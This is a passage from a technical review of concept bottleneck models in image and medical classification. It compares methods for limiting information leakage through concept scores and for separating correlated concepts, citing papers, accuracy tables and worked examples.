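| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 almost never got all 112 bird concepts right, but it identified the species as well as the other models. The autoregressive model was equally accurate on species and predicted the concepts far better.

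The bird result on CUB is weaker evidence because all images of a species share the same concept labels. Only about 200 combinations of the 112 concept values occur, and the first few concepts soon narrow these to one species, which fixes the rest. The autoregressive model got every concept right almost exactly as often as it got the species right, as would happen if it identified the species and looked up its concepts. On the hospital records, where no such shortcut exists, it gained only about two points over the ordinary hard model on either measure. On CUB, the hard models also used a two-layer label predictor while the soft ones used a linear one, so rounding was not the only difference between them.

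According to the published times, the autoregressive model took about 4.6 hours to train on the bird photographs, compared with 53 minutes for a soft model.

Later tests were less favourable to autoregressive models. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that an autoregressive model got 94.2% of individual concept values right, against 80.9% for a soft CBM, but identified only 67.0% of bird species, against 73.8% for the soft model. It also took 3 to 14 times as long to train, depending on the dataset.

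### Side channels that take over the prediction

Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed binary units to deal with missing concepts, using 20 units for the hospital records and 100 for the birds. The label loss trains these units to supply what the named concepts lack. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes other forms of side channel, such as a vector computed from the input.

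A small additional network guesses the unnamed units from the named concepts alone. With it, a user can switch the side channel off and get a prediction based only on the concepts. Comparing the two kinds of prediction also gives an estimate of how complete the concept set is:

completeness = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

In the two-out-of-three task with two annotated concepts, the concepts provide 0.5 of the label's 1 bit, so the completeness is 0.5.

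When Havasi and colleagues withheld concepts, the side channel raised the hard model's accuracy to that of a leaky soft model. Switching it off returned the accuracy to that of a hard model without one. Corrections remained about as effective as in a model with all the concepts, except on CUB when the model had only one or two groups of concepts and the user had made few corrections. One likely reason is that the label predictor learned from true concepts alongside the side channel, much as it does under L_int.

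This design does not guarantee such a result. A channel with 100 zero-or-one units can easily encode the label itself. If the side channel predicts the label well, the label loss does not push the predictor to use the concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the model does not use its concepts and correcting them has no effect on its prediction.

Their own model, CREAM, restrains the side channel by dropout. During training, it removes the entire channel at random with probability p, so the label predictor must also learn to work from the concepts alone. They measure the result with concept channel importance (CCI), the concepts' share of the model's predictive power:

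CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_y)

Here φ_c is the average reduction in loss from adding the concepts to a model that has neither input and to one that already has the side channel. φ_y is the corresponding average for adding the side channel. Suppose the concepts alone reduce the loss by 0.6, the side channel alone by 0.9 and both together by 1.0. Then φ_c is (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35, φ_y is (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65, and the CCI is 0.35.

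Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend a CCI above 0.5. Models with almost no dropout fell short of this, and models with a higher CCI gained more from corrections. But the threshold only weakly guarantees that a model needs its concepts. If the concepts and the side channel could each predict every label alone, φ_c and φ_y would be equal and the CCI would be exactly 0.5, even though the model could predict the labels without its concepts.

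CREAM also restricts which concepts can affect which classes. The user supplies a graph of permitted links, and the model sets all other connections to zero. In FashionMNIST, a dataset of small images of ten kinds of clothing and accessories, the classes "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt" depend only on the concept "tops". The eight concepts separate the ten classes into only six groups, so a classifier using only the true concept values can reach at most 60% accuracy. Adding three seasonal concepts makes the concept set complete.

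| Model | FashionMNIST, 8 concepts | FashionMNIST, 11 concepts | CUB, 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor on true concepts | 60.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Network without concepts | 92.7% | 92.7% | 74.9% |
| Soft CBM | 91.2% | 92.0% | 73.8% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 52.3% | 90.7% | 67.0% |
| CREAM, no side channel | 57.1% | 92.3% | 71.1% |
| CREAM, side channel | 92.4% | 92.4% | 72.9% |

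With eight concepts, the soft CBM exceeded the limit by 31 points, entirely because of leakage. CREAM without its side channel stayed below the limit, even though it also uses soft scores. Its accuracy rose to 90.3% when Kalampalikis and colleagues removed the restrictions on links from concepts to classes and treated the concepts as independent, so those restrictions had been preventing leakage.

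These methods probably do not block every leak. A single "tops" score could still separate three classes if it were 0.55 for T-shirts, 0.75 for pullovers and 0.95 for shirts, since a linear predictor can assign each range to a different class. The test also counts leakage only when accuracy exceeds the 60% limit, so a model that leaks a little could still pass if its other mistakes keep accuracy under that limit.

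CREAM took between 1 and 2.5 times as long to train as a soft CBM, and it requires someone to draw the graph. On incomplete concept sets, it kept the accuracy of an ordinary network even with dropout close to 1. Dropout therefore trains the model to work without the side channel, but the model can still rely on the channel when it is on. On the noisy bird photographs of the previous section, an active side channel spoiled fully corrected predictions, so being able to switch it off matters most for such inputs.

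### Minimal concept bottlenecks

Hard concepts filter a score after the network has computed it. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) instead change how the score is trained. They observe that the usual concept loss requires each score to contain its concept but allows it to contain other information too, so even a score that encoded the whole image would satisfy the loss.

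Their minimal CBM adds an information bottleneck, a training objective that limits how much a representation retains. For each concept, it minimises

I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ)

where Zⱼ is the score before any sigmoid. This is the information the score contains about the input once the true concept is known. A value of zero means that the score depends on the image only through its own concept. The objective therefore covers information about the label, about other concepts and about irrelevant details such as the background.

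Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large network, so Almudévar and colleagues minimise an upper bound. They choose a target distribution q(zⱼ|cⱼ) that depends only on the concept, and use

I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ) ≤ average of KL( p(zⱼ|x) ‖ q(zⱼ|cⱼ) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one distribution is from another. The bound holds because the two sides differ by another such divergence, which is never negative. In the model, the network computes a value fⱼ(x) and adds random noise with a variance of 1. The target has the same variance and is centred on 3 if the concept is present and on −3 if it is absent. The divergence then reduces to half the squared distance between fⱼ(x) and the target, and the full training loss is, up to constant factors:

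L = Ly + β · (concept losses) + γ · Σⱼ (fⱼ(x) − targetⱼ)²

The new term penalises differences that barely affect the concept loss, such as the earlier one between logits of 4.6 and 6.9. Their squared distances from 3 are about 2.6 and 15, so the second logit receives a much larger penalty. The noise then hides small variations that remain. If a score's root-mean-square distance from its target is 0.1, the bound limits the information it carries beyond its concept to at most 0.007 bits, as long as the model keeps adding the noise.

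A minimal CBM also makes corrections better defined. To correct a concept in an ordinary CBM with logits, the user has to substitute a percentile of the training scores, whereas a minimal CBM has a fixed target for every concept value. A minimal CBM can also treat wing colour as a single concept with several values, so that a wing cannot be red and brown at once.

Almudévar and colleagues tested the models with deliberately incomplete concept sets. In MPI3D, a dataset of objects on a robot arm, the label was the object's shape and the concepts omitted the arm's horizontal position. In 3dshapes, the label was also the shape, and the concepts omitted the floor and wall colours. For CUB, they kept twelve groups of attributes and withheld fifteen. They measured leakage as I(N;Z|C)/H(N), the share of a missing property N's entropy that the scores Z remove beyond what the true concepts C remove.

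| Leakage of missing properties | MPI3D | 3dshapes | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 35.0% | 45.5% | 19.8% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| CBM | 28.1% | 18.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 28.2% | 18.4% | 18.2% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Minimal CBM, low γ | 10.7% | 2.5% | 18.0% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 0.7% |

The autoregressive model's figures are for its scores before rounding. Its label predictor receives only the rounded scores, so the figures overstate the leakage in its predictions. On the two synthetic tasks, ordinary CBMs also retained properties unrelated to the label, such as the viewing angle in 3dshapes. The minimal CBM removed these properties at every γ.

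| Label accuracy | MPI3D | 3dshapes | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 99.9% | 100% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 24.2% | 29.7% | 68.9% | 75.5% | 89.9% |
| Minimal CBM, low γ | 92.7% | 100% | 72.4% | 78.3% | 90.6% |
| Minimal CBM, medium γ | 46.0% | 32.2% | 70.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 24.9% | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

At high γ, the minimal CBM's accuracy on the synthetic tasks fell to about that of the hard autoregressive model, which confirms that the leakage had stopped. Concept accuracy barely changed, dropping by at most half a point on the three photographic datasets.

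At low γ on 3dshapes, the leakage measure misses some of the leakage. The concept scores revealed only 2.5% of the missing colours, yet the model always predicted the shape correctly, while models confined to the named concepts did so about 30% of the time. The scores must therefore have encoded the shape itself. Because the leakage measure covers only missing properties, the accuracy table is better evidence of when leakage stops.

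The penalty clearly failed on CIFAR-10, where even a high γ left almost all the leakage in place. Almudévar and colleagues say that complete removal remains difficult on highly varied data and suggest that it depends on the capacity of the network. Another possible explanation is the form of the penalty itself. If the image leaves a concept uncertain, with probability p of being present, the score that minimises the average squared distance is 3(2p − 1), which is 1.8 at p = 0.8. The score then reflects the network's uncertainty, just as an ordinary soft score does, and uncertainty can be informative about the label, as *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* showed with ambiguous inputs. Little uncertainty remained on the synthetic images, where every concept prediction was right, but much more remained on CIFAR-10, where about 15% of concept values were wrong.

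When users corrected concepts, the low and medium settings of γ gave the best results, especially if users corrected only some of the concepts. These settings did not have the least leakage, so someone has to choose γ. An ordinary CBM could get worse after several corrections. On AwA2, where no model leaked much, the methods hardly differed. The penalty adds almost nothing to the network, so the extra computation is negligible.

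### Confining leakage to branches of a tree

In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) make leakage visible instead of removing it. They first train a decision tree on the true concepts. Each leaf of this tree holds a group of inputs that the hard concepts cannot usefully divide further, given a minimum group size. For each leaf, they then try to grow a second tree, with the same minimum size, that may use the soft scores of the concepts on the path to that leaf. If the second tree can split the group, the soft scores must contain information that the hard values lack.

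The reduction in label entropy measures the leak at each split. Suppose a leaf contains 50 photographs of each of two species, and a soft score divides them into two groups, one with 40 of the first species and 10 of the second, and the other with 10 of the first and 40 of the second. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.72, so the leak is 0.28 bits. This figure comes from the training data, so chance patterns can inflate it, although the minimum group size limits this.

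In one case, the hard tree could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The second tree separated them by checking whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was below 70%. A user can read this rule and either accept it or stop at the hard leaf, which only narrows the answer to these two species.

On handwritten digits described by their length, thickness and other measurements, the hard tree was 47.2% accurate and the extended tree 49.6%. Accuracy in predicting whether intensive-care patients would recover rose from 81.7% to 82.1%. The gains were small because the encoder had never been trained on the label. With a jointly trained encoder and a low λ, the extended tree reached 83.2% on the digits, but concept accuracy fell from 89.9% to 83.4%. The method therefore controls where leakage can affect a prediction, but not how much leakage occurs. Ragkousis and Parbhoo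 acknowledge that the merged trees become hard to inspect on very large datasets.

### Fixed links from concepts to classes

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* starts from the finding that even hard values of meaningless concepts can help predict a label. Its model, SupCBM, uses a fixed table of which concepts belong to which class instead of a trained label predictor, and scores each class by adding up the probabilities of that class's concepts. GPT-4 generates the concepts by listing the visible parts of each class and describing each part by shape, colour or size, which gives two-level concepts such as "beak: pointed".

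This blocks one kind of code completely. If cats and dogs had exactly the same concepts, they would always get the same total, however the encoder adjusted the individual scores. If a second class had every concept of the first and some others, the first could never score higher than the second.

The training method allows concept scores to reflect the class rather than the concept itself. Each training image receives only concepts listed for its own class, filtered by an image-and-text model that picks the best-matching descriptions of each part, and the label loss also trains the encoder. If "fan tail" is listed for goldfish and for no other fish, the model can score it correctly by detecting goldfish, whether or not the tail is in view. The fixed table limits how the label prediction can use the scores, but training still rewards scores that represent the class. The paper reports accuracy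 comparable to that of ordinary networks and much less leakage than earlier CBMs. As with the class-level bird labels, though, high accuracy on such concepts does not show that the model detects them in the image.

### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) treated leakage as a change between training and test conditions. In the digit experiment, an encoder learned about fours and fives, and its scores then helped classify other digits. More supervision on fours and fives cannot prevent this and may make it worse, because a score that represents these digits more faithfully also contains more information about whatever correlates with them.

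A GlanceNet learns both to classify its inputs and to reconstruct them. It divides its internal representation into concept scores, which the linear label predictor uses, and other values used only for reconstruction. These other values can encode details that no concept describes, so the concept scores don't have to. Concept annotations for some of the data tie each score to the property it is meant to represent.

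At test time, a GlanceNet does not classify an input if its representation lies far from the typical representation of every class or if its reconstruction is poor. A network trained on fours and fives rejects a three for the first reason and an eight for the second. Marconato and colleagues report that GlanceNets avoided leakage in their experiments and matched the accuracy of existing concept-based models.

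Rejecting unfamiliar inputs cannot prevent leakage on familiar ones, which is where it usually occurs when concepts are missing. In the two-out-of-three task, the third concept varies throughout training, so nothing at test time looks unusual. The training objective may even encourage this leakage, because it pulls the representation of each input towards the centre of its class, and scores that cluster by class contain label information. The minimal CBM instead pulls each score towards a value set by the concept alone. *GlanceNets* does protect against noisy or foreign images, but it gives no answer for them. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) adds that the method needs a moderate but not trivial number of annotations.

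### Accuracy with an incomplete concept set

Any method that prevents leakage also loses the accuracy that depended on it. The table shows the size of this loss in tests with missing concepts. Each row compares a method with a soft model from the same test.

| Method | Test | Accuracy | Soft model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard autoregressive | FashionMNIST, 8 concepts | 52.3% | 91.2% |
| CREAM, no side channel | FashionMNIST, 8 concepts | 57.1% | 91.2% |
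| CREAM, side channel | FashionMNIST, 8 concepts | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | MPI3D | 24.9% | 99.9% |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | CUB, 12 groups | 73.5% | 77.6% |
| Extended tree, separate encoder | CUB, 45 concepts | 47.4% | 55.6% |

Only the side-channel method kept its accuracy, because it moves the missing information to a separate channel instead of removing it. The extended tree is less than one percentage point more accurate than its hard version, which reaches 46.5%. SupCBM instead uses a language model to supply more concepts. A GlanceNet withholds answers on unfamiliar inputs and leaves its answers on familiar ones unchanged.

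The loss in accuracy depends much more on the concept set than on the method. It can be estimated before building the model by training a flexible predictor on the true concepts, or from the completeness score of Havasi and colleagues. CUB is a poor guide to the loss on other datasets because every bird of a species has the same class-level attributes, and a modest number of them is nearly enough to identify the species. With twelve groups of these attributes, the hard autoregressive model still identified 75.5% of species, two percentage points below a network without concepts.

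## Methods that address correlation in the data and annotations

Limiting the information in a concept score does not determine which property the score detects. In the earlier example of hearts on grey backgrounds, a "grey background" score that detects hearts has the same concept loss as one that detects backgrounds. Rounding changes neither score, and the minimal CBM's penalty is the same for both, because knowing that the shape is a heart adds no information beyond the concept label. The same problem arises when two concepts always occur together.

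Only images that contain one concept but not the other can separate the two. If each concept is present in half the images and their correlation is ρ, such images make up a share (1 − ρ)/2 of the total. That is 5% at a correlation of 0.9, 3% at 0.94 and none at 1.

### Shapes that always appear together

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, measured what happens as these images become rarer. They generated full datasets of 10,000 images, each showing two to four of six 3D shapes, and trained networks to report which shapes were present. There was no task label, so any failure had to come from the concepts alone. They correlated one pair of shapes in the training images and tested the networks on images without that correlation.

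The first pair was a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces). Accuracy on the torus never dropped, but accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, and at lower correlations when there was less training data. Therefore, both the number and the share of separating images seem to matter.

Heidemann and colleagues then trained networks on every possible pair with a correlation of 1. The table shows some of the results. The last column lists any shape outside the pair whose accuracy fell below 90%.

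| Pair | First shape | Second shape | Other shape affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | Sphere, 82.3% |
| Cube and torus | 44.0% | 100.0% | Cylinder, 77.2% |
| Cylinder and cone | 44.5% | 98.5% | Cube, 74.2% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% | None |
| Cone and torus | 67.2% | 77.5% | None |

In the first three rows, the network seems to have learned one shape and used it to predict both. If test images are equally likely to contain two, three or four different shapes, chosen at random, any two given shapes are both present or both absent in 44% of the images. A network that predicted an icosphere exactly when a torus was present would therefore be right about the icosphere 44% of the time, which is almost exactly the measured accuracy. In the last two rows, the network only partly learned each shape.

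The drop in accuracy on other shapes probably comes from shared features. Cubes and cylinders look alike, so a network that never learns to recognise cubes may lack features it needs for cylinders. Training a separate network for each shape raised cylinder accuracy by 21 points when the cube was paired with the torus, which supports this explanation, but it did not generally help the paired shapes.

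An ordinary test set, with the same correlations as the training data, did not reveal the problem. Heidemann and colleagues recommend comparing accuracy on images where two concepts agree and on images where they differ. On CUB, the gap was largest for strongly correlated concepts. On a dataset of German traffic signs, they could make the comparison for only 18 of 903 concept pairs, because the others lacked suitable images. For one of the 18, the digits "1" and "2", erasing the "1" from an example sign barely changed either score, while erasing the "2" changed both.

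### Giving more weight to the exceptions

To address the correlation between the two shapes, they multiplied the loss on images that contain only one of them. They trained a separate network for each shape.

| Shape and its correlated partner | Correlation | Accuracy without weighting | Accuracy with weighting | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere, with torus | 0.88 | 93.4% | 97.0% | 12 |
| Cube, with cone | 0.89 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 12 |
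| Icosphere, with torus | 0.94 | 71.9% | 80.6% | 14 |
| Cube, with cone | 0.94 | 75.6% | 83.2% | 18 |

Weighting clearly helped but did not restore the accuracy of networks trained on uncorrelated shapes. At a correlation of 0.94, a weight of 14 raises the exceptions from 3% of the images to about 30% of the total weight, but they are still the same few images. At a correlation of 1, there are no exceptions to weight. The best weight also varied and would be hard to find without uncorrelated test images. Heidemann and colleagues tested only one correlated pair at a time, whereas real datasets usually have many.

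### The label as an instrument

*Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) addresses correlation between a concept's annotation and something else in the image. In one CUB photograph of a pelagic cormorant, the colour of the scene and its reflections led an annotator to record a green back, which is rare in that species. The lighting is a confounder, an unobserved common cause, because it affects both the photograph and the annotation. A network can learn to predict "green back" from green light, even though green light does not cause a bird to have a green back, or the reverse.

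Their causal graph starts with the species, which influences the bird's true concepts, and these influence the photograph. The confounder influences the photograph and the recorded concepts. A direct link from species to photograph represents visible differences that no concept describes. With y for the species, d for the true concepts, u for the confounder and c for the annotations, the graph assumes that

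d = f₁(y) + noise

c = d + h(u)

To remove h(u), Bahadori and Heckerman borrow a method from economics. An instrument is a quantity that is related to the variable of interest but independent of the confounder. Two-stage regression first predicts the variable from the instrument, then uses the prediction in place of the variable. Since the prediction depends only on the instrument, it contains nothing from the confounder. Here the instrument is the species label, and the procedure has three steps:

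1. Replace each photograph's annotations with their expected value for its species, E[c|y]. For bird species, this is simply the average annotation.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the photographs.
3. Train a label predictor on the predicted concepts, drawing several samples from the network's predicted distribution to allow for its uncertainty.

Under the assumptions, E[c|y] equals f₁(y) plus a constant, which the method subtracts at the end. For example, if reflections raise the recorded greenness equally often in every species, all the averages rise by the same amount. But if one species usually swims on green water, its average rises more and the error remains. The method requires the confounder to be independent of the label, so it does not handle the typical shortcut, where the background predicts the species.

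The graph also requires the label to cause the concepts, which is plausible for bird species but not for a diagnosis that doctors derive from the concepts. A standard instrument must affect the outcome only through the variable of interest, but here the species also affects the photograph directly. Bahadori and Heckerman handle this by fitting the path through the concepts first and assigning only the remainder to the direct path.

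On synthetic data that satisfied the assumptions, an ordinary two-stage model remained biased even with more training data. The corrected model's concepts were closer to the true ones, and converged to the true ones when the confounder and the label affected separate dimensions of the data.

On CUB, Bahadori and Heckerman used all 312 attributes and scored each from 0 to 1 according to the annotator's answer and certainty. For 112 attributes, a network predicted the annotation from the photograph more accurately than the species average did. They interpret this as possible evidence of noise or confounding, but the same result would occur if birds of one species really differed and the network could detect the differences. Their method raised top-five species accuracy from 39.5% to 49.3%. In a second test, they removed the concepts each method ranked least important and retrained the label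 predictor, and the corrected model lost a smaller share of its accuracy.

These gains do not show that the model uses the right part of the bird. The correction relies on species averages, which the majority vote of Koh and colleagues rounds to zeros and ones, so it makes each concept a function of the species. This fixes the cormorant's annotation, which was recorded as 1. The corrected model predicted 0.11, close to the species average of 0.12. But like the majority vote, the correction erases real variation within a species and rewards a model for inferring concepts from the species. The method is therefore better suited to removing annotation errors than to separating a concept from the label.

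### Losses that separate representations

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, add two terms to the training loss of a CBM. The first trains the layer before the concept scores to predict the task label directly. Their name for this design is coop-CBM, and its final label still comes from the concepts. The second term, the concept orthogonal loss, compares the vectors q that this layer produces for different images:

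L = (1 − s_same) + λ |s_different|

Here s_same measures the cosine similarity between images that share a concept value, and s_different measures it between images that do not. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Training pushes s_same towards 1 and s_different towards 0.

Without any shift, the full method identified the species correctly in 84.1% of CUB images, compared with 80.1% for a joint CBM and 82.3% for a network without concepts. The orthogonal loss raised the joint CBM's concept accuracy from 93.2% to 96.4%. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou also gave each species a background colour that appeared in 80% of its training images but only 30% of its shifted test images. In a separate test, they added random noise to the concept values, in amounts that depended on the species.

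| Model | Usual backgrounds | Shifted backgrounds | Noisy concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 86.9% | 27.7% | Not tested |
| Joint CBM | 83.6% | 32.9% | 71.0% |
| CEM | 84.0% | 34.0% | 71.2% |
| Coop-CBM | 84.9% | 35.4% | 71.9% |
| Coop-CBM with orthogonal loss | 85.8% | 36.2% | 72.7% |

The new method scored highest among the concept-based models in every column, but it still lost about 50 points when the backgrounds changed. Its lead of 3.3 points over the joint CBM is small compared with the reported spread of more than two points for each model. Noisy concepts reduced its lead over the joint CBM from 4.0 points to 1.7. Across seven kinds of image corruption, such as blur and fog, it averaged 64.9% and the joint CBM averaged 63.4%.

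The effect on shortcuts is limited, probably because the formula separates images with different concept values rather than separating the concepts from each other. If two concepts always agree, they define the same pairs of images, so the loss cannot distinguish them. With class-level annotations, the loss also encourages the network to group images by species. The reported concept accuracies of 96% to 97% suggest that the CUB experiments used such annotations, since the audit's models matched per-image labels only about 80% of the time. The direct label loss further encourages the network to represent the species.

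### Removing a concept and retraining

People can sometimes recognize that a concept is a shortcut, and *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) lets users delete such concepts from a bottleneck. The bottleneck's concepts come from the data or from a text list, without per-image annotations. Deletion alone can fail because other concepts may carry the same information, or because a model that relied heavily on the shortcut may have little else to use. Ordinary retraining on the same biased images may then bring the shortcut back.

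Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. It first records how strongly each deleted concept was active in every image. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the real combinations of activation and label from combinations in which the labels have been shuffled. If η is the probability that a combination is shuffled, the image gets the weight

u = η / (1 − η)

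Suppose half the training images show waterbirds and half show landbirds, and 95% of each have the matching background. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled data, so their weight is about 0.53. Waterbirds on land make up only 2.5% of the real data, so their weight is 10. After weighting, all four combinations of bird and background have the same total weight, so the background no longer predicts the bird.

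Very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters images that have low weights. For example, it may paste a patch of bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water and keep the label. Unlike weighting alone, this creates new exceptions to the correlation.

Six people chose which concepts to delete from two kinds of model. PIP-Net uses recurring image patches as concepts, and the post-hoc CBM uses text descriptions. The table shows each model's accuracy on its worst group in two datasets with known shortcuts. Waterbirds was built so that models can use the background to predict the class, and its groups are combinations of class and background. MetaShift has a different shortcut.

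| Treatment | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deletion hurt the post-hoc CBM, probably because it had only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net. After ordinary retraining, the post-hoc CBM's five most important concepts for waterbirds included "water", and those for landbirds included "bamboo". After CBDebug, both lists contained only features of birds.

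The 51.9% has a standard deviation of 16 points, so the size of that gain is uncertain, and weighting without altered images did slightly better there. When a language model chose the concepts, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, from 8.7% to 51.3%, but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. The method requires someone to recognise the shortcut and the model to have a concept for it. It also treats a deleted concept as irrelevant to every class, so it cannot handle a background that is misleading for one class and informative for another.

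### Concept activation vectors

CME uses classifiers to read concept values from networks that are already trained. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, instead represent a concept as a direction in a layer's activation space. A user collects images of the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the layer's activations for the two sets, and the vector perpendicular to its decision boundary is the concept activation vector (CAV).

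Kim and colleagues test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra" by calculating how the network's zebra score changes when the activations move slightly along the vector that represents stripes. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which the zebra score rises. They repeat the test with many random image sets and reject concepts whose TCAV scores do not consistently differ from 0.5.

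Correlated concepts produce overlapping vectors because examples of one concept often contain the other. Suppose a layer represents red by a direction r and triangles by a direction t, at right angles and of equal length. Each property is present in half the images, and their correlation is ρ. One simple way to obtain a CAV is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. This gives r + ρt for red and t + ρr for triangles, and the cosine similarity between them is

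2ρ / (1 + ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 gives a similarity of 0.8, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.99. A trained linear classifier can reduce this similarity, but it may still use the correlated property, as Kumar and colleagues proved for probes.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut et al., 2024) reports this overlap in networks trained on images of coloured, textured shapes. The vectors for red and triangle showed no positive association when the concepts occurred independently, but were nearly as similar as two vectors for the same concept when they occurred only together. In an intermediate dataset, only triangles could be red. The network recognised every striped triangle in the test images, so it probably did not depend on red. Yet red received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangle", because its vector pointed partly towards triangles.

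When the concepts were mutually exclusive colors, the vector for red also encoded "not blue" and "not green", so a TCAV score for red reflected all three.

### Making the vectors orthogonal

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, train all the vectors together and penalise overlap:

L = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²_F

L_CAV measures how well the vectors fit the concept labels. The rows of C are the concept vectors, so CCᵀ contains their cosine similarities, and the penalty is zero when every vector has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. An additional weight can concentrate the penalty on chosen pairs of vectors. The method does not change the network.

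They tested the method on the 40 attributes in CelebA and on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds in which they gave each beak type a particular tail 70% of the time. In two image networks, the vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal with little loss of average concept AUC. The effect varied by concept, and on CelebA "pale skin" became easier to recognise while "young" became harder. With α between 0.0001 and 1, average AUC in one network was slightly higher than without the penalty. Much larger values of α produced vectors that were orthogonal but no longer matched their concepts.

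A high AUC on correlated data is weak evidence that concepts have been separated, since a vector that mixes beard and necktie can detect either one well. Editing images is a better test. When Erogullari and colleagues moved a face along the ordinary "necktie" vector in an image generator, a moustache and glasses appeared as well. The orthogonal vector added the necktie with much less effect on the rest of the image. They show this only for example faces.

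For their numerical test, they deliberately created a shortcut by adding a timestamp to 40% of the blond training images and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box that often appeared with the timestamp. They then tried to remove the network's reliance on the timestamp by subtracting the timestamp's vector from the activations. Subtracting the ordinary vector slightly improved accuracy on images with timestamps but clearly reduced it on clean images, because this removed other information too. Subtracting the orthogonal vector gave good accuracy on both.

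Orthogonality is an assumption about how the network represents concepts, and it may be wrong. In the example of red and triangles, the closest orthogonal pair to the two mixed vectors is exactly r and t, but only because r and t are themselves orthogonal. A network may represent beards and moustaches by overlapping directions because they look alike, and then no orthogonal pair can match both. Kim and colleagues regard such overlap as natural for related concepts. If red and triangle always occur together, both mixed vectors equal r + t, and many orthogonal pairs fit them equally well, so the penalty cannot identify r and t.

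### Choosing images and annotations

More images that break the correlation would help every method here. Heidemann and colleagues suggest repeating such images in training, generating synthetic ones, or marking a concept's location in a few images. Synthetic images can supply combinations that are missing from the data, which repetition and weighting cannot do.

The choice of comparison images also affects CAVs. Kim and colleagues train some vectors on one concept against related ones, such as stripes against dots and meshes, so that these vectors do not capture what the textures share. For skin-lesion concepts, Nicolson and colleagues found that the classifiers were 50% to 65% accurate with random comparison images and 60% to 75% accurate with images that experts had marked as lacking the concept.

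Per-image annotation is necessary if a concept varies within a class, but its errors are especially harmful when the correlation is strong. Suppose two concepts really differ in 3% of images, and annotators mislabel one of them in 5%. The recorded values then differ in 7.7% of images, and 63% of those differences are annotation errors. Giving these images 14 times the weight would mostly amplify errors.

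Having several people annotate each image can reduce this noise without averaging over the whole class. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right 90% of the time and a majority vote of five 94%. Extra annotators multiply the cost, however, and don't correct errors caused by the photograph itself. Five people looking at the cormorant in green light might all record a green back. If the budget is limited, extra annotators are most useful on the apparent exceptions, because the training depends most on those images.
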